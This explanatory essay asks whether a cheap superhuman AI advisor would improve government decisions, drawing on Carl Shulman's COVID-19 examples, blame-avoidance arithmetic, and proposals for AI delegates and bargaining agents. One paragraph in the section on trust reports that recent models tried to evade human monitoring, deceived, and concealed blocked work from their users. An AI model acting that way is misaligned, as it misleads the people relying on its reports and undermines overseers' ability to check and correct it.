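# Would a near-free superhuman AI advisor for everyone change how governments and societies decide?

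## What the question asks and what it assumes

In July 2024, 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and runs an interview podcast, asked how culture, government and people's ability to coordinate would change if AI put "a fast and near-free superhuman advisor in everyone's pocket". The question introduced the second half of an interview with Carl Shulman, a researcher who has worked out in unusual detail what very capable AI might do to economies and states. It concerns a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual work people do, and assumes that this AI is reasonably aligned with human goals.

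Governments already rely on advice. A finance minister has economists and a large company has lawyers and lobbyists, while a town councillor may have one part-time clerk and a voter has the news. Good advice is scarce because advisors take decades to train, and most of it goes to those who can pay. In this report, an AI advisor is an AI system that answers questions and recommends actions but leaves the decision to a person. An AI delegate acts for a person in politics or administration, for example by filing a comment on a proposed rule or by negotiating. Companies already sell products similar to delegates. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) describes OpenAI's "dots", which watch a user's email and calendar without prompting, browse websites, and pay for things once the user confirms.

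The idea is a little older than the interview. *AGI and the division of powers within government*, an April 2023 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, described a hypothetical AI that could evaluate regulations better than human analysts, plan election campaigns, manage geopolitics and write better Supreme Court opinions. The post said little about the case in which everyone can use such a service, since that case raises few questions about unequal political access. It was mostly about what happens if the service is expensive or restricted. The answer therefore depends a good deal on what one assumes about the advisor.

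### Four assumptions and how far they hold

The phrase from 80,000 Hours explicitly assumes that the advisor is superhuman, that it costs next to nothing, and that everyone has it. Shulman's interview also depends on the assumption that people can trust it. As of December 2026, some of these four assumptions are much closer to true than others.

Superhuman advice is advice more accurate or more useful than the best human experts would give on the same question. Public models now do much of the skilled work behind a policy decision. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's strongest public model, scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra, which was then eleven weeks old, on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments, at under a third of the cost. Another test is closer to the work of a legislature's budget office. The model has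 to find figures in real spreadsheets and reports and work out how they fit together, and one task asks what California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. A minister's office would want a standard this strict, under which four right answers out of five count as a failure.

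These tests have answer keys, but there is none for a question like whether a city should close its centre to cars, because the results arrive years later and nobody observes what the other choice would have brought. Shulman has such questions in mind when he talks about extending expert advice into what people now treat as subjective judgement, such as social science, the intentions of foreign leaders and the political consequences of a legal manoeuvre. He thinks progress on them is possible because some people already answer them better than others. Researchers can score forecasts most easily, because they can check them against events. For the other questions, superhuman advice is still an assumption, though a much more plausible one than in 2024.

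The near-free price is easier to assume. AI companies charge developers by the token, a piece of text about three quarters of an English word long. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output. If an official sends a question with 7,500 words of background, about 10,000 tokens, and the model produces another 10,000 tokens of reasoning and answer, the exchange costs 48 cents. It would cost 0.6 cents with GPT-6 Luna, a small model whose September 2026 prices appear in The Indian Express' *OpenAI expands GPT-6 lineup with cheaper Sol and Luna models*. Shulman expects the price of top-quality work to fall much further. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, he reasons from the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. Hardware that did the same work on the same power would need only one cent of electricity for professional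 work that now costs hundreds of dollars.

People who pay nothing get the small models. In August 2026 OpenAI gave free users unlimited text chat with GPT-5.6 Luna and a button that makes the model spend longer on hard questions, as Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6* reported. In OpenAI's internal tests, Luna made 62% fewer factual errors than the earlier GPT-5.5 Instant. But OpenAI left free users out when it released GPT-6 Astra in September, and Engadget's *How to use GPT-6 Astra when it rolls out to you* gave the allowance on the Plus subscription as roughly 5 to 45 messages every five hours. So people can get decent advice for almost nothing, but the best advice still requires a cheap subscription. The difference hardly matters for a question about a tax form, but it could matter in a lawsuit or an election campaign, where what counts is having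 better advice than the other side.

ChatGPT had 200 million weekly users in August 2024, the month after the interview, according to the table of OpenAI's announcements in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). It now has more than 1.2 billion, of whom about one in twelve pays. Google's Gemini app had reached a billion monthly users by August 2026, according to TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, though many people will appear in both counts.

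Microsoft's estimates are lower. For the second quarter of 2026, the company put the share of the world's 15-to-64-year-olds who had used any generative AI tool at 18.8%. Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026) breaks this down into 28.8% in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South. The total is about a billion people, fewer than the reported weekly users of ChatGPT alone. Part of the gap arises because one person can hold two accounts and some users are younger than 15 or older than 64. Microsoft probably also undercounts users. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) explains that the company starts with anonymised data from its own products and adjusts for device share, internet access and population. The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) adds that the data only partly capture use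 on Apple devices and are limited for Russia, Iran and China.

Not everyone in the world has access to an AI advisor. The United Nations agency for digital technologies, ITU (2026), estimates that 2 billion people are still offline, with 93% of people online in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones. In a rich democracy, almost anyone who wants an AI advisor can have one, but that doesn't mean most people consult one, let alone about politics. Access could also become unequal inside a government. The Marginal Revolution post raises the questions of whether a president could claim the best system as a kind of weapon and veto other people's use of it, and whether the opposition would get the same service as the party in power.

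Trust is the weakest of the four. A trustworthy advisor reports its best estimate, and its users have good reason to believe that it does. An advisor can meet the first condition and fail the second. In Shulman's example, a person asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and receives a recommendation that suits OpenAI very well. The recommendation might be correct, but the person would have trouble telling whether it was.

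Current models do not reliably meet the first condition either. OpenAI itself warned in September that GPT-6 Astra sometimes tries to evade human monitoring. Later that month the company called off the launch of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that the model departed too often from its instructions, tended to deceive, and did not always disclose the steps it had taken, as TVN24 relayed from the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI did release the GPT-6.2 models, but it conceded that in two tests they were more likely than before to conceal that something had blocked their work, such as a missing file or a search tool that was down, according to Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol*. Such concealment matters in government because a minister who gets a confident briefing on a report the model could not open is worse off than one who gets no briefing.

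### One decision from beginning to end

"Better decisions" is too vague a phrase to argue about, because a public decision involves several connected tasks and advice helps with some more than others. The response to COVID-19, an example Shulman also uses, illustrates these tasks.

Before a government can respond to a problem, someone has to notice it. Shulman suggests that when patients with an unknown illness came into hospitals in Wuhan, local officials may have delayed telling their superiors because a panic could hurt their careers. Political scientists call this *blame avoidance*, which means choosing the option that others are least likely to hold against you, even when another would serve the public better. Software that reads hospital admissions could flag such a cluster of cases, and officials who asked an AI advisor what to do could later cite its answer to protect themselves from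 blame.

An advisor would also need facts. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the national public health agency, botched its own test for the virus and meanwhile kept others from testing. An advisor could have identified that bottleneck in the first week, but it could not have supplied the missing results, because people would still have had to take the swabs.

Advice applies most directly to forecasting questions, such as how far the virus would spread and how soon a vaccine could exist. Many people expected a long wait for a vaccine because earlier ones had taken years. Shulman thinks they made too little allowance for new vaccine technology and for how much faster governments were willing to move.

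Choosing comes next, and the role of advice depends on the choice. Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid for mass production of vaccines before trials had shown whether they worked, was a gamble whose stakes an advisor can calculate. But closing schools meant weighing children's learning against other people's infections, and even a perfect forecast of both would leave open how much learning to give up to prevent infections.

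A government then has to carry out what it has chosen. A president who wants vaccines sooner must work through agencies, manufacturers and review boards, and never sees most of their work. This is an example of the *principal-agent problem*, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your aims when you cannot watch everything they do. An advisor that reads every progress report could find where the work has stalled, and Shulman mentions commissions that went home for the weekend when they could have decided three days earlier. Advice can do less about a lack of *state capacity*, a government's ability to carry out what it has decided. A parliament can vote to give every village free vaccines but have no refrigerated lorries to deliver them. An advisor might find the cheapest way to get lorries, but the government would still need people to drive them.

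Finally, voters may or may not hold the government to account. *Rational ignorance* is a voter's choice to stay uninformed because one vote almost never decides an election. Someone may sensibly spend a weekend comparing cars and five minutes comparing candidates, because their choice determines which car they get but almost never who wins the election. Voters who do pay attention can still blame the wrong people. In Shulman's example, leaders don't cause a hurricane but do run the response, so a voter who is worse off afterwards needs to distinguish the harm caused by the storm from the harm caused by the response. A near-free advisor could do that in seconds. Becoming informed would take much less time and effort, but the odds of casting the deciding vote wouldn't change.

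### What might change, and who expects it to

The question covers three outcomes. The first is whether governments would choose policies that better serve people's aims. The second is institutional capacity, meaning whether ministries, courts and local authorities could carry out more of what they decide, and do it faster. The third is whether the balance between governments and private actors would change, since companies, lobbies and rich individuals would have the same advisor or a better one. One outcome can improve without the others. A health ministry might pick the right vaccine policy and still fail to deliver it, and a tax authority could double its power of analysis and still lose ground to the firms it audits if they tripled theirs.

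There are four competing views on what would happen. Shulman, the most hopeful, argues that if everyone could consult advice they had good reason to believe, bad decisions would become so hard to defend that government would improve greatly. Others reply that organised interests would still outmatch well-informed citizens, who would need AI delegates to act for them where officials write rules and settle cases. Sceptics expect political decisions to change little, because lack of knowledge is only part of the problem; people in politics also want different things and are fighting over who gets to decide. The most pessimistic view is that cheap advice would shift power dangerously towards whoever controls the systems or can act on their output fastest.

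Some of this disagreement is about values, but much of it is about factual questions: how well AI can forecast politics and policy, whether anyone can check that its advice is honest, whether citizens would believe the advice and vote based on it, whether officials act on better evidence when they have it, and whether governments or private actors would gain more capacity.

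## The case that honest advice would greatly improve government

Shulman argues that a lot of bad government comes from leaders misjudging what will keep them in office, which is mostly what they want. An uncontrolled epidemic, for example, can lose a president an election or damage a ruling party for years. He doesn't expect AI to make politicians more public-spirited, but an advisor that forecast such political damage early would give even a selfish leader a reason to act. Leaders can also get advice they trust more easily than most people can, because they can have allies or subordinates build the system, or at least inspect it. As Shulman points out in the interview with 80,000 Hours, they don't have to convince anyone else that the system is honest before they change their own behaviour.

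If the public knew the advice, leaders would also feel pressure from outside to follow it. Shulman imagines a system called HonestGPT whose recommendations everyone knows. A politician who overrules it and turns out to be wrong will look worse than one who guessed wrong without any advice. Politicians who follow it can cite the recommendation in their defense if the decision goes badly.

Leaders also have too few trusted experts to follow a policy through every agency and factory, however determined they are. AI could do that work and tell the leader which rule or official is holding the policy up.

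Finally, better-informed voters could blame and reward the right people. Shulman thinks that even if voters judged correctly only whether they were better off than four years ago, politicians would have a strong reason to make them better off. One obstacle is that news can mislead without containing a false sentence, for example by reporting every crime that members of one group commit. He suggests testing what an article leads readers to believe about questions with known answers, such as what government statistics show about wheat production in Iowa. With AI, a watchdog group could afford to check a billion claims with methods like this.

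These mechanisms don't all need the same people to trust the AI. Private forecasts and AI staff would help a leader even if nobody else trusted it. Protection from blame and better voting require a large part of the public to accept the same advice, which is much harder to achieve.

### COVID-19 from prevention to vaccination

Shulman's main example is the COVID-19 pandemic, and he thinks trustworthy advisors would have prevented much of it. This section follows his account in order because an advisor can help more when officials don't know what to do than when they know but have reasons not to do it.

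He begins with spending on prevention, years before the outbreak. He puts the damage from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion. If a loss of that size has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected loss is 0.01 × $10 trillion, or $100 billion a year. A programme that eliminated the risk would be worth up to that much every year, and one that halved it up to $50 billion.

The true figure is probably higher. *Global health 2050*, a report on the world's health priorities, cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that COVID-19 caused up to $13.8 trillion in lost output. It also reports simulations that put the yearly chance of a pandemic killing at least 25 million people, about the toll of COVID-19, at 2–3%. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of roughly $280 billion to $410 billion a year, not counting the value of the lives lost. The modellers stress how uncertain their probabilities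 are, but this estimate would have to be several times too high for Shulman's $100 billion to be an overestimate.

Governments could have read a similar calculation two years before the pandemic. In *Pandemic risk*, published in December 2017, Fan, Jamison and Summers estimated the yearly chance of an influenza pandemic of each severity and multiplied it by the losses, which gave an average of 720,000 deaths and about $500 billion a year, or 0.6% of the world's income. Most of the $500 billion was the value of the lives, since earlier studies had put lost income alone at about $80 billion. Lawrence Summers had been US Treasury secretary, so the warning came from a mainstream source. A superhuman advisor might have refined the estimate, but not having an estimate doesn't explain why governments spent so little.

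Politicians' incentives might limit how much honest advice improves government. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared American disaster spending with election returns and found that voters reward the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one. They also estimated that a dollar of preparation prevents about $15 of later damage. If they are right, this is a problem for Shulman's argument, because an honest advisor would tell a president who wants to win re-election that relief cheques work better than flood walls.

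More recent research is more favorable to Shulman's argument. *The politics of disaster prevention* (2026) reports majority support for prevention that held up when the researchers varied the wording, presented counterarguments, and made people choose between prevention and lower taxes or more relief. Election results also suggested that voters act on these views. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), one of the researchers tells officials that a backlash is unlikely if the spending isn't wasteful, has support from both parties, and is explained. Many politicians seem not to know this. *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a 2035 Initiative brief based on a 2022 study, reports that legislators typically believe the public cares more about help after disasters. If politicians neglect prevention because they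 misread voters, what looks like a bad incentive is partly a mistake that an advisor could correct.

Information also changes voters' preferences somewhat. In *Ready When the Big One Comes*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparation and relief. People who received no extra information put about $44 million into preparation. Those who read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion put in about $5 million more. Having lived through a disaster made no clear difference. The effect of the information is real but small for such a large difference in cost, and the money was imaginary.

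Even voters who know that prevention pays off may have trouble judging a politician's motives. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, built a mathematical model in which politicians know their own motives but voters don't. Fully rational voters in the model are certain that incumbents spend too little on prevention, yet still re-elect them at very high rates. An advisor would have to help people judge whether a politician is proposing a dam to stop floods or to please a contractor, which is harder than telling them that dams pay off.

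Shulman next considers the local officials in Wuhan who may have held back the first reports. If they did, bad incentives for local officials left national leaders uninformed. He would give both groups AI advisors. National leaders would get a forecast of what an uncontrolled outbreak could do to the economy and the party's reputation, based on hospital data and local news as well as official reports. Local officials would get a recommendation that served the whole country and that they could cite in their defense if they raised the alarm.

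Earlier notice of COVID-19 would have helped, though it might not have stopped the virus. *Global health 2050* explains that health authorities contained SARS, a related disease, within six months and without a vaccine, partly because people rarely passed it on before they had symptoms. COVID-19 was much harder to contain. The report also shows that a warning alone didn't make every government act. A paper in *The Lancet* warned of a pandemic risk on 24 January 2020, and by then Thailand, Taiwan, Japan and Hong Kong had begun serious responses. Western governments had the same warning but wasted most of February. An advisor that everyone consulted might have made the warning harder to overlook, but it would have been repeating what was already published.

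Shulman is not quite right that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) kept others from testing while its own test was failing, because laboratories needed authorisation from a different agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), a review by the US health department's watchdog, describes confusion more than prohibition. Many laboratories didn't know they could apply to use their own tests. The FDA authorised the CDC's test on 4 February and no other until 29 February. It assumed that dozens of public laboratories were using the CDC's test, and learned only on 21 February, after press reports prompted it to ask, that just seven were.

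Near-free advice could have fixed much of this. An advisor in each laboratory could have explained how to apply, and one at the FDA could have counted the working laboratories within days. Other obstacles were physical. To get authorisation, a developer needed samples of the virus to show that its test worked. Of the 226 developers who answered the watchdog's question about such material, 173 had found it hard to get.

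The test's failure also had mixed causes. The CDC gave the job to a research laboratory with two or three scientists and a budget of at most $300,000 a year. HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023) reports that the lead scientist asked for about 20 more people and got about 13, some of them part-time. The laboratory had no written procedures for making test kits and sent them out before it had finished checking them. AI staff could have drafted the procedures and handled the regulatory paperwork, both skills the scientist had asked for, but they couldn't have provided a second clean room. KQED's *CDC Report* describes an internal review which found that laboratory officials knew the kit had a high failure rate and sent it out anyway. They didn't need an advisor to tell them about the problem, but they might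 have decided differently if they had known that someone above them would see the same test results that afternoon.

Shulman thinks the American government was right to launch Operation Warp Speed but was too timid. By his own estimates, spending ten times as much or more on early vaccine production would have paid for itself, and European governments that haggled over prices lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved. He attributes the caution partly to politicians who didn't understand the economics and partly to fear of embarrassment. A minister who buys a vaccine that fails has visibly wasted money, but few people will blame a minister if a vaccine arrives three months later than it could have.

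Challenge trials would have sped up vaccine development further. Researchers in these trials vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately expose them to the virus, so they don't have to wait for people to catch it by chance. President Trump wanted a vaccine before the November 2020 election. Shulman thinks an advisor whose only task was to get the president re-elected would have recommended challenge trials and listed what was slowing them down, such as disputes over which version of the virus to give to volunteers. This is the best case for AI as a source of staff, because the president had a good incentive and the trouble lay with agencies he couldn't monitor. But this argument assumes that the delays served no purpose, and the record on testing gives some reason for caution. When the FDA let makers of antibody tests sell them without prior review, 164 commercial tests were on the market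 by the end of April 2020, and some were bad enough that the agency had to step in again.

The last example is vaccine refusal. Shulman thinks conservative hostility to the vaccines after the Biden administration took over killed a disproportionate number of conservatives. He hopes they would listen if the same facts came from Grok, the AI made by Elon Musk's company, because they don't see Musk as a political opponent. Doctors and health agencies were already giving this advice for free. A different source might have helped where party loyalty kept people from accepting it, but only if they believed that source.

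### When advice protects an official

A simple calculation illustrates how the fear of embarrassment can affect a decision. Suppose an official must decide whether to act on a warning and cares only about avoiding blame. Let *p* be the chance that the disaster is coming. If the official does nothing, the expected blame is *p* times the blame for a missed disaster. If the official acts, it is (1 − *p*) times the blame for a false alarm. The official acts when the first number is larger.

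Suppose the chance of disaster is 20%, and an official would get 10 units of blame for missing it and 5 for a false alarm. The expected blame is 0.2 × 10 = 2 for doing nothing and 0.8 × 5 = 4 for acting, so the official does nothing. If a well-known advisor has publicly recommended acting, missing the disaster is much harder to excuse, so that blame rises to 30. A false alarm is easy to excuse, so that blame falls to 1. The expected blame is now 6 for doing nothing and 0.8 for acting, so the official acts, even though the chance of disaster is still 20%.

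The official acts only if the probability of a disaster exceeds a threshold, which is the blame for a false alarm divided by the sum of the blames for a false alarm and for a missed disaster. Advice to act lowers this threshold from 5/15, or one in three, to 1/31, about 3%, which may be far too low if acting means closing an airport. If the advisor recommends waiting, the threshold rises, because an official who closes the airport anyway will look foolish. Either way, the official ends up following the advice, which is an improvement only if the advice is good.

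Private advice does much less. It can change the official's estimate of the danger, but the blame stays at 10 and 5 because nobody outside the office knows about the advice. An official who learns privately that the chance of disaster is 50% will act, since the expected blame is 5 for doing nothing and 2.5 for acting. One who learns that it is 20% still won't. So private advice helps with likely disasters but not with unlikely, terrible ones, which include most pandemics and are the cases where Shulman's argument most depends on it. Giving everyone an advisor doesn't make the official's advice public. A journalist can put the same question to the same model, but without the hospital admissions data the answer will be vaguer. Governments would have to publish the advice or the data behind it.

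Disagreement between advisors also weakens the effect. If one prominent system recommends acting and another recommends waiting, the official can cite one of them to defend either choice. Suppose the blame then shifts only to 15 for a missed disaster and 4 for a false alarm. The expected blame is 3 for doing nothing and 3.2 for acting, so the official is again slightly better off doing nothing.

Shulman expects honest advisors to agree more often than people do. Computer scientists on the left and on the right could each train a model to predict events accurately, then use interpretability techniques to examine its internal representations and find out what it treats as true. He thinks their models would give the same answers, much as geologists of different religions agree about plate tectonics. Bystanders who can't follow the technical work could still see that rivals had reached the same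 result. Shulman admits that his argument depends on different parties being able to trust the AI, and it remains a separate question whether anyone can do this checking reliably.

He also has in mind questions that the evidence leaves partly open. If the most reasonable estimate is that a claim is 70% likely to be true, its supporters tend to treat it as certain and its opponents as false. A shared estimate of 70% would be a big improvement. It wouldn't settle what to do, though, since two officials who accept it can still disagree about which mistake would be worse.

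### How much 5% of voters could matter

Most people will probably never ask an AI to audit their government, but Shulman argues that the effect could still be enormous if just 5% of voters took such audits seriously and switched sides because of them.

Say a governing party leads by 52% to 48%. If 5% of all voters switch from the government to the opposition, the government loses by 47% to 53%. The margin moves by 10 points, from a lead of 4 to a deficit of 6, because each voter who switches subtracts a vote from one side and adds one to the other. If the same people stayed at home instead, the margin would move by only about half as much.

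Voters who follow an advisor's assessment wouldn't all start on the same side. If they make up 10% of voters and half of them already support the government, it would gain 5 points by winning over the rest and drop 5 by losing the whole group. The gap between those outcomes is still 10 points, which few politicians would ignore in a close race, though it would matter little in a district that one party wins by 30 points.

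The group's votes also have to shift in the same direction. A pensioner who owns a house and a student who rents a room could ask the same honest advisor which party will leave them better off and get different, correct answers, so their votes would cancel out. The argument works best where nearly everyone wants the same result and governments differ in how well they deliver it, as with the response to a hurricane. On taxes or immigration, much of the effect could disappear.

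### Wiblin's objections

One objection from Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman, is that some things may be impossible to know, however intelligent the advisor, because the necessary experiments can't be run. Shulman answers that people understand disease and the economy far better than they did 200 years ago, and that AI would greatly multiply the effort going into such questions. He adds that the advice wouldn't have to be very accurate to be much better than what politicians use now. He partly accepts the objection for the economy as a whole, since there is only one history to learn from. He thinks a superintelligent forecaster would do much better than today's economists, but would learn far less than if it could observe billions of planets with different economies.

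Shulman also points to the gains from better rules of inquiry. Perhaps half the studies in prestigious journals hold up when other researchers repeat them. Some journals now accept or reject a study based on its plan, before anyone has seen the results, and he says these studies hold up much better. He proposes finding out which rules of reasoning make AI systems most accurate on questions with known answers, then applying them to harder questions. This is reasonable, but it gives less assurance the further a question is from anything researchers could check.

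Wiblin next worried that people already believe all kinds of nonsense and might distrust even a source with an excellent record. Shulman's main answer was that the people who matter most at first are those who already hold power, and they can get advice from systems their own side has built. He compared winning everyone else's trust to the slower acceptance of science, whose practical results won over most institutions and much of the public, even though religious and political authorities often had strong reasons to resist it. That comparison suggests that people may eventually trust AI advice, but it is less reassuring about a pandemic, when they have only weeks to decide.

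Shulman has the most trouble with the objection that politics is a contest. Trump's opponents were less keen on a fast vaccine before the election than after it, and Wiblin asks whether they wouldn't have used their own advisors to find out how to slow it down. Shulman replies that most activists, officials and voters would be horrified by deliberate sabotage if they could see it. Obstruction works when the public blames the wrong side. He mentions the accusation that Republicans in Congress blocked legislation under President Obama and then campaigned on the fact that nothing had got done. Advisors that showed the public who caused the gridlock would make the tactic less effective.

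His answer to the contest objection therefore depends on voters who would check. It does not protect a leader with a private advisor. The opposition's advisor would also be good at finding ways to delay that look prudent, such as asking for one more safety review. Some of those requests would be sincere and some would be correct, and a voter's advisor would have to identify which.

Shulman expects AI, overall, to make public knowledge either much better or much worse than it is today. It could get worse partly because people could also use advisors to entrench what they already believe, but his best guess is that it will get much better.

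### Watching leaders as well as advising them

Ozzie Gooen's *A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI* argues that because a small number of people in governments and companies make a large share of the decisions that matter, better tools for them could have more effect than better tools for the whole public. Gooen wants AI to both advise and monitor these people, so that an organisation might have, say, a 99.99% chance of neither lying nor taking bribes.

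Human institutions rarely come close to that. If each member of a team of 20 independently has a 99% chance of staying honest for a year, the chance that all of them do is 0.99 to the 20th power, or about 82%. Gooen argues that few leaders would let other people monitor them around the clock, but that they might accept an AI that reported serious misconduct and kept everything else private. This would also ease the old problem of who oversees the overseers, because outside evaluators could test the monitoring system thoroughly without seeing the private material it handles.

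Such monitoring would fill a gap in Shulman's account. His advisor makes leaders more effective at whatever they want, and he relies on elections to keep those wants roughly in line with the public's. Gooen's monitor would act as a direct check on leaders. Gooen accepts that it could backfire if people came to trust an organisation simply because it used AI, and thinks the way to find out whether the benefits outweigh the harms is to try it. The proposal also doesn't solve the political problem that the leaders who most need watching have the least reason to agree to it. Gooen suggests beginning with AI companies, which governments could require to meet rising standards of conduct before building more powerful systems.

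A commenter on Gooen's essay raised a problem that also applies to Shulman's argument. Leaders now need thousands of officials to carry out a policy, and those officials also supply most of the information leaders depend on. Officials can object, leak or stall, and the commenter suspected that this has stopped some truly horrible ideas. If AI took over much of their work, it would remove this check on leaders along with the delays, which is also why people worry about coups.

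Gooen was not persuaded that large bureaucracies make leaders behave better, and noted that start-ups tend to get worse as they add managers. The commenter answered that successful start-ups are a select group with unusually good founders, so they have more room to get worse, while governments get their leaders and checks through a very different process. The commenter added that serving the decision-maker well is different from making good decisions, and Gooen agreed. Gooen would like AI to assist existing officials, perhaps with more people in government than now. Those officials would still restrain leaders only if leaders needed their consent to get anything done. In the vaccine example, Shulman's advisor is valuable because it shows the president how to get around officials who stand in the way, and it would be just as useful to a president whose officials were right to object.

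## The case that citizens need AI delegates as well as information

With Shulman's advisor, a resident could learn in a minute that the city council was about to make a bad decision about their street. They would still have to write to the council, go to the meeting and remember the vote at the next election. Advice makes it much easier to know what a government is doing but only a little easier to do anything about it, and companies already pay lobbyists and lawyers to do both. So some writers think citizens need AI delegates as well as advice.

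Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, makes this case in Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence*. He starts with the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician who traced the Enlightenment and modern democracy to the printing press because it made copies cheap. Printing spread information, but readers still had to find what they needed and make sense of it. AI can do much of that for them, so Hall thinks it could change government more than printing did. The comparison also worries him because Europe took about two centuries to work through the wars and propaganda that came with printing. And while many towns had their own presses, a few companies run the leading AI models and can alter them remotely.

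Hall divides the task into three layers. The information layer consists of tools that help voters and officials understand politics. He cites research linking fuller newspaper coverage to better-informed voters and harder-working legislators, though his lab found that AI voting advice in Japan relied on whichever party's website the models could read. Delegates belong to the representation layer. Politicians can follow their own ideology, do favours for special interests or get lazy because voters don't have time to watch them, but a delegate could watch them all the time.

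The governance layer consists of the rules that bind the delegates and the companies behind them. AI companies have published documents describing how their models should behave, some of them called constitutions, but each company interprets and enforces its own document and can rewrite it at any time. Hall would like companies, governments and the public to negotiate binding limits. He suggests, for example, that a company could promise to accept outside reviewers with the power to halt its work, provided its competitors accept them too. He admits that companies rarely give up power voluntarily, and that none of regulation, competition or public pressure is currently strong enough to make them.

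### A tenant and a council vote

Suppose a city council is about to vote on whether landlords may add renovation costs to the rent, and a tenant has an AI delegate that does most of what Hall has in mind. Each of the delegate's tasks eases a different part of the principal-agent problem between the tenant and the people in government who should serve them.

The delegate first reads every council agenda and notices that item 14 affects the tenant's building. Without the delegate, the councillor could count on most tenants not knowing about the vote. The delegate then explains that if the landlord spends $12,000 on each flat and may recover the money over ten years, the rent goes up by $100 a month. This narrows the gap in expertise that would otherwise let the councillor easily present the measure as a plan for better housing.

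Next, the delegate drafts a comment for the tenant to approve, saying they would pay $30 a month for new windows but not $100 for a new lobby. Politicians often don't know what the people they represent want. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, describes how elections are decided by a few large issues, so the winner has to guess what voters want on the rest. The councillor can learn something from this comment that they couldn't learn from a vote, unless it arrives among thousands of other AI-written ones. A reader of one essay on AI agents pointed out that some effort is useful because it shows who really cares, and a letter that took an evening to write showed that.

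If the measure passes, the delegate finds the city's rent rebate for people on low incomes and fills in the form. The principal-agent problem is now with the housing office, which may neglect a programme if the people entitled to it don't know about it. Finally, because voters can only punish or reward a vote they have heard about, the delegate reports how the councillor voted and compares the vote with the councillor's campaign promises. This makes it harder for the councillor to tell tenants one thing and landlords another.

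Séb Krier (2026), who works on policy at Google DeepMind, imagines that a local councillor would also have 1,000 AI agents, and that residents would have better tools for holding the councillor to account. He argues that the "rules of the game" matter more than ever if people can easily get what they want done and can no longer count on inefficiency to hold others back. The commenter on Gooen's essay had a similar worry, that officials would no longer be able to slow a leader down.

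### Bargaining over noise

Krier also proposes, more radically, letting delegates settle some disputes without the council. *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* builds on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and a neighbour could reach a deal that left both better off without a regulator. In practice people have to find each other, negotiate and enforce what they agree, and these *transaction costs* often exceed what the deal is worth. Governments therefore impose one rule on everybody. In Krier's version, a delivery lorry's agent would see that a family with an asthmatic child wants a high price for diesel fumes on its street, and would either pay it or send the lorry another way. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, also expects AI agents to collapse these costs.

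For example, a bar might want to hold one late concert that would earn it $500. Of the 20 households nearby, 18 would put up with the noise for $10 each. A nurse with an early shift would want $60 and a family with a newborn $120, so the total harm is 180 + 60 + 120 = $360. If the households have a right to quiet, the bar can pay them between $360 and $500 and still come out ahead. If the bar has a right to make noise, the households would have to offer at least $500 to stop the concert, which is more than quiet is worth to them. The concert goes ahead in both cases, as Coase's argument predicts, but the households are paid only if they have the right to quiet.

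Whether the deal happens also depends on the cost of negotiating it. The concert is worth $140 more to the bar than it costs the neighbours. If negotiating takes $15 of time per household, or $300 in total, nobody will bother. If agents can do it for 50 cents per household, the total is $10 and the deal is worth making.

Bargaining can still go wrong if some people have little money. Suppose the concert would earn only $300, so that the harm exceeds the gain. If the neighbours have a right to quiet, they keep their evening, because the bar won't pay $360 to earn $300. If the bar has a right to make noise, the neighbours have to pay it at least $300 to cancel. The family would need $120 to feel compensated for the noise but has only $40 to spare, so the neighbours can raise at most $180 + $60 + $40 = $280, and the concert goes ahead.

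Krier accepts that wealth affects the outcome, and suggests free basic agents for people who can't pay, like public defenders. A free agent might negotiate as well as the bar's, but the family would still have only $40. For matters such as the character of a neighbourhood, he would give everyone an equal vote, whatever their wealth. But if the bar in the original example offered every household $15, 18 of them would gain and could outvote the two that suffered most.

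Holdouts are another difficulty. In the $500 version, the nurse's agent might work out that there is $140 to spare and ask for $200 instead of $60. If the family's agent does the same and asks for $260, the total rises to $640 and the deal collapses, even though everyone could have gained from it. Cleverer agents don't obviously help, since an agent that is better at finding deals is also better at working out how much the other side can afford.

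Krier's answer is a bargaining club. Each household privately enters the least it would accept, and software turns the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the deal goes through, every household receives the same price, so exaggerating doesn't bring in more money. But the family would need a common price of $120, or $2,400 for 20 households, and the bar would refuse. Paying each household its own minimum would cost only $360, but it would give them a reason to exaggerate again. Krier also suggests charging people a percentage of the price they claim. At 10%, most of the neighbours would pay $1 and the family $12, which would discourage exaggeration but also charge the family more because it has a baby.

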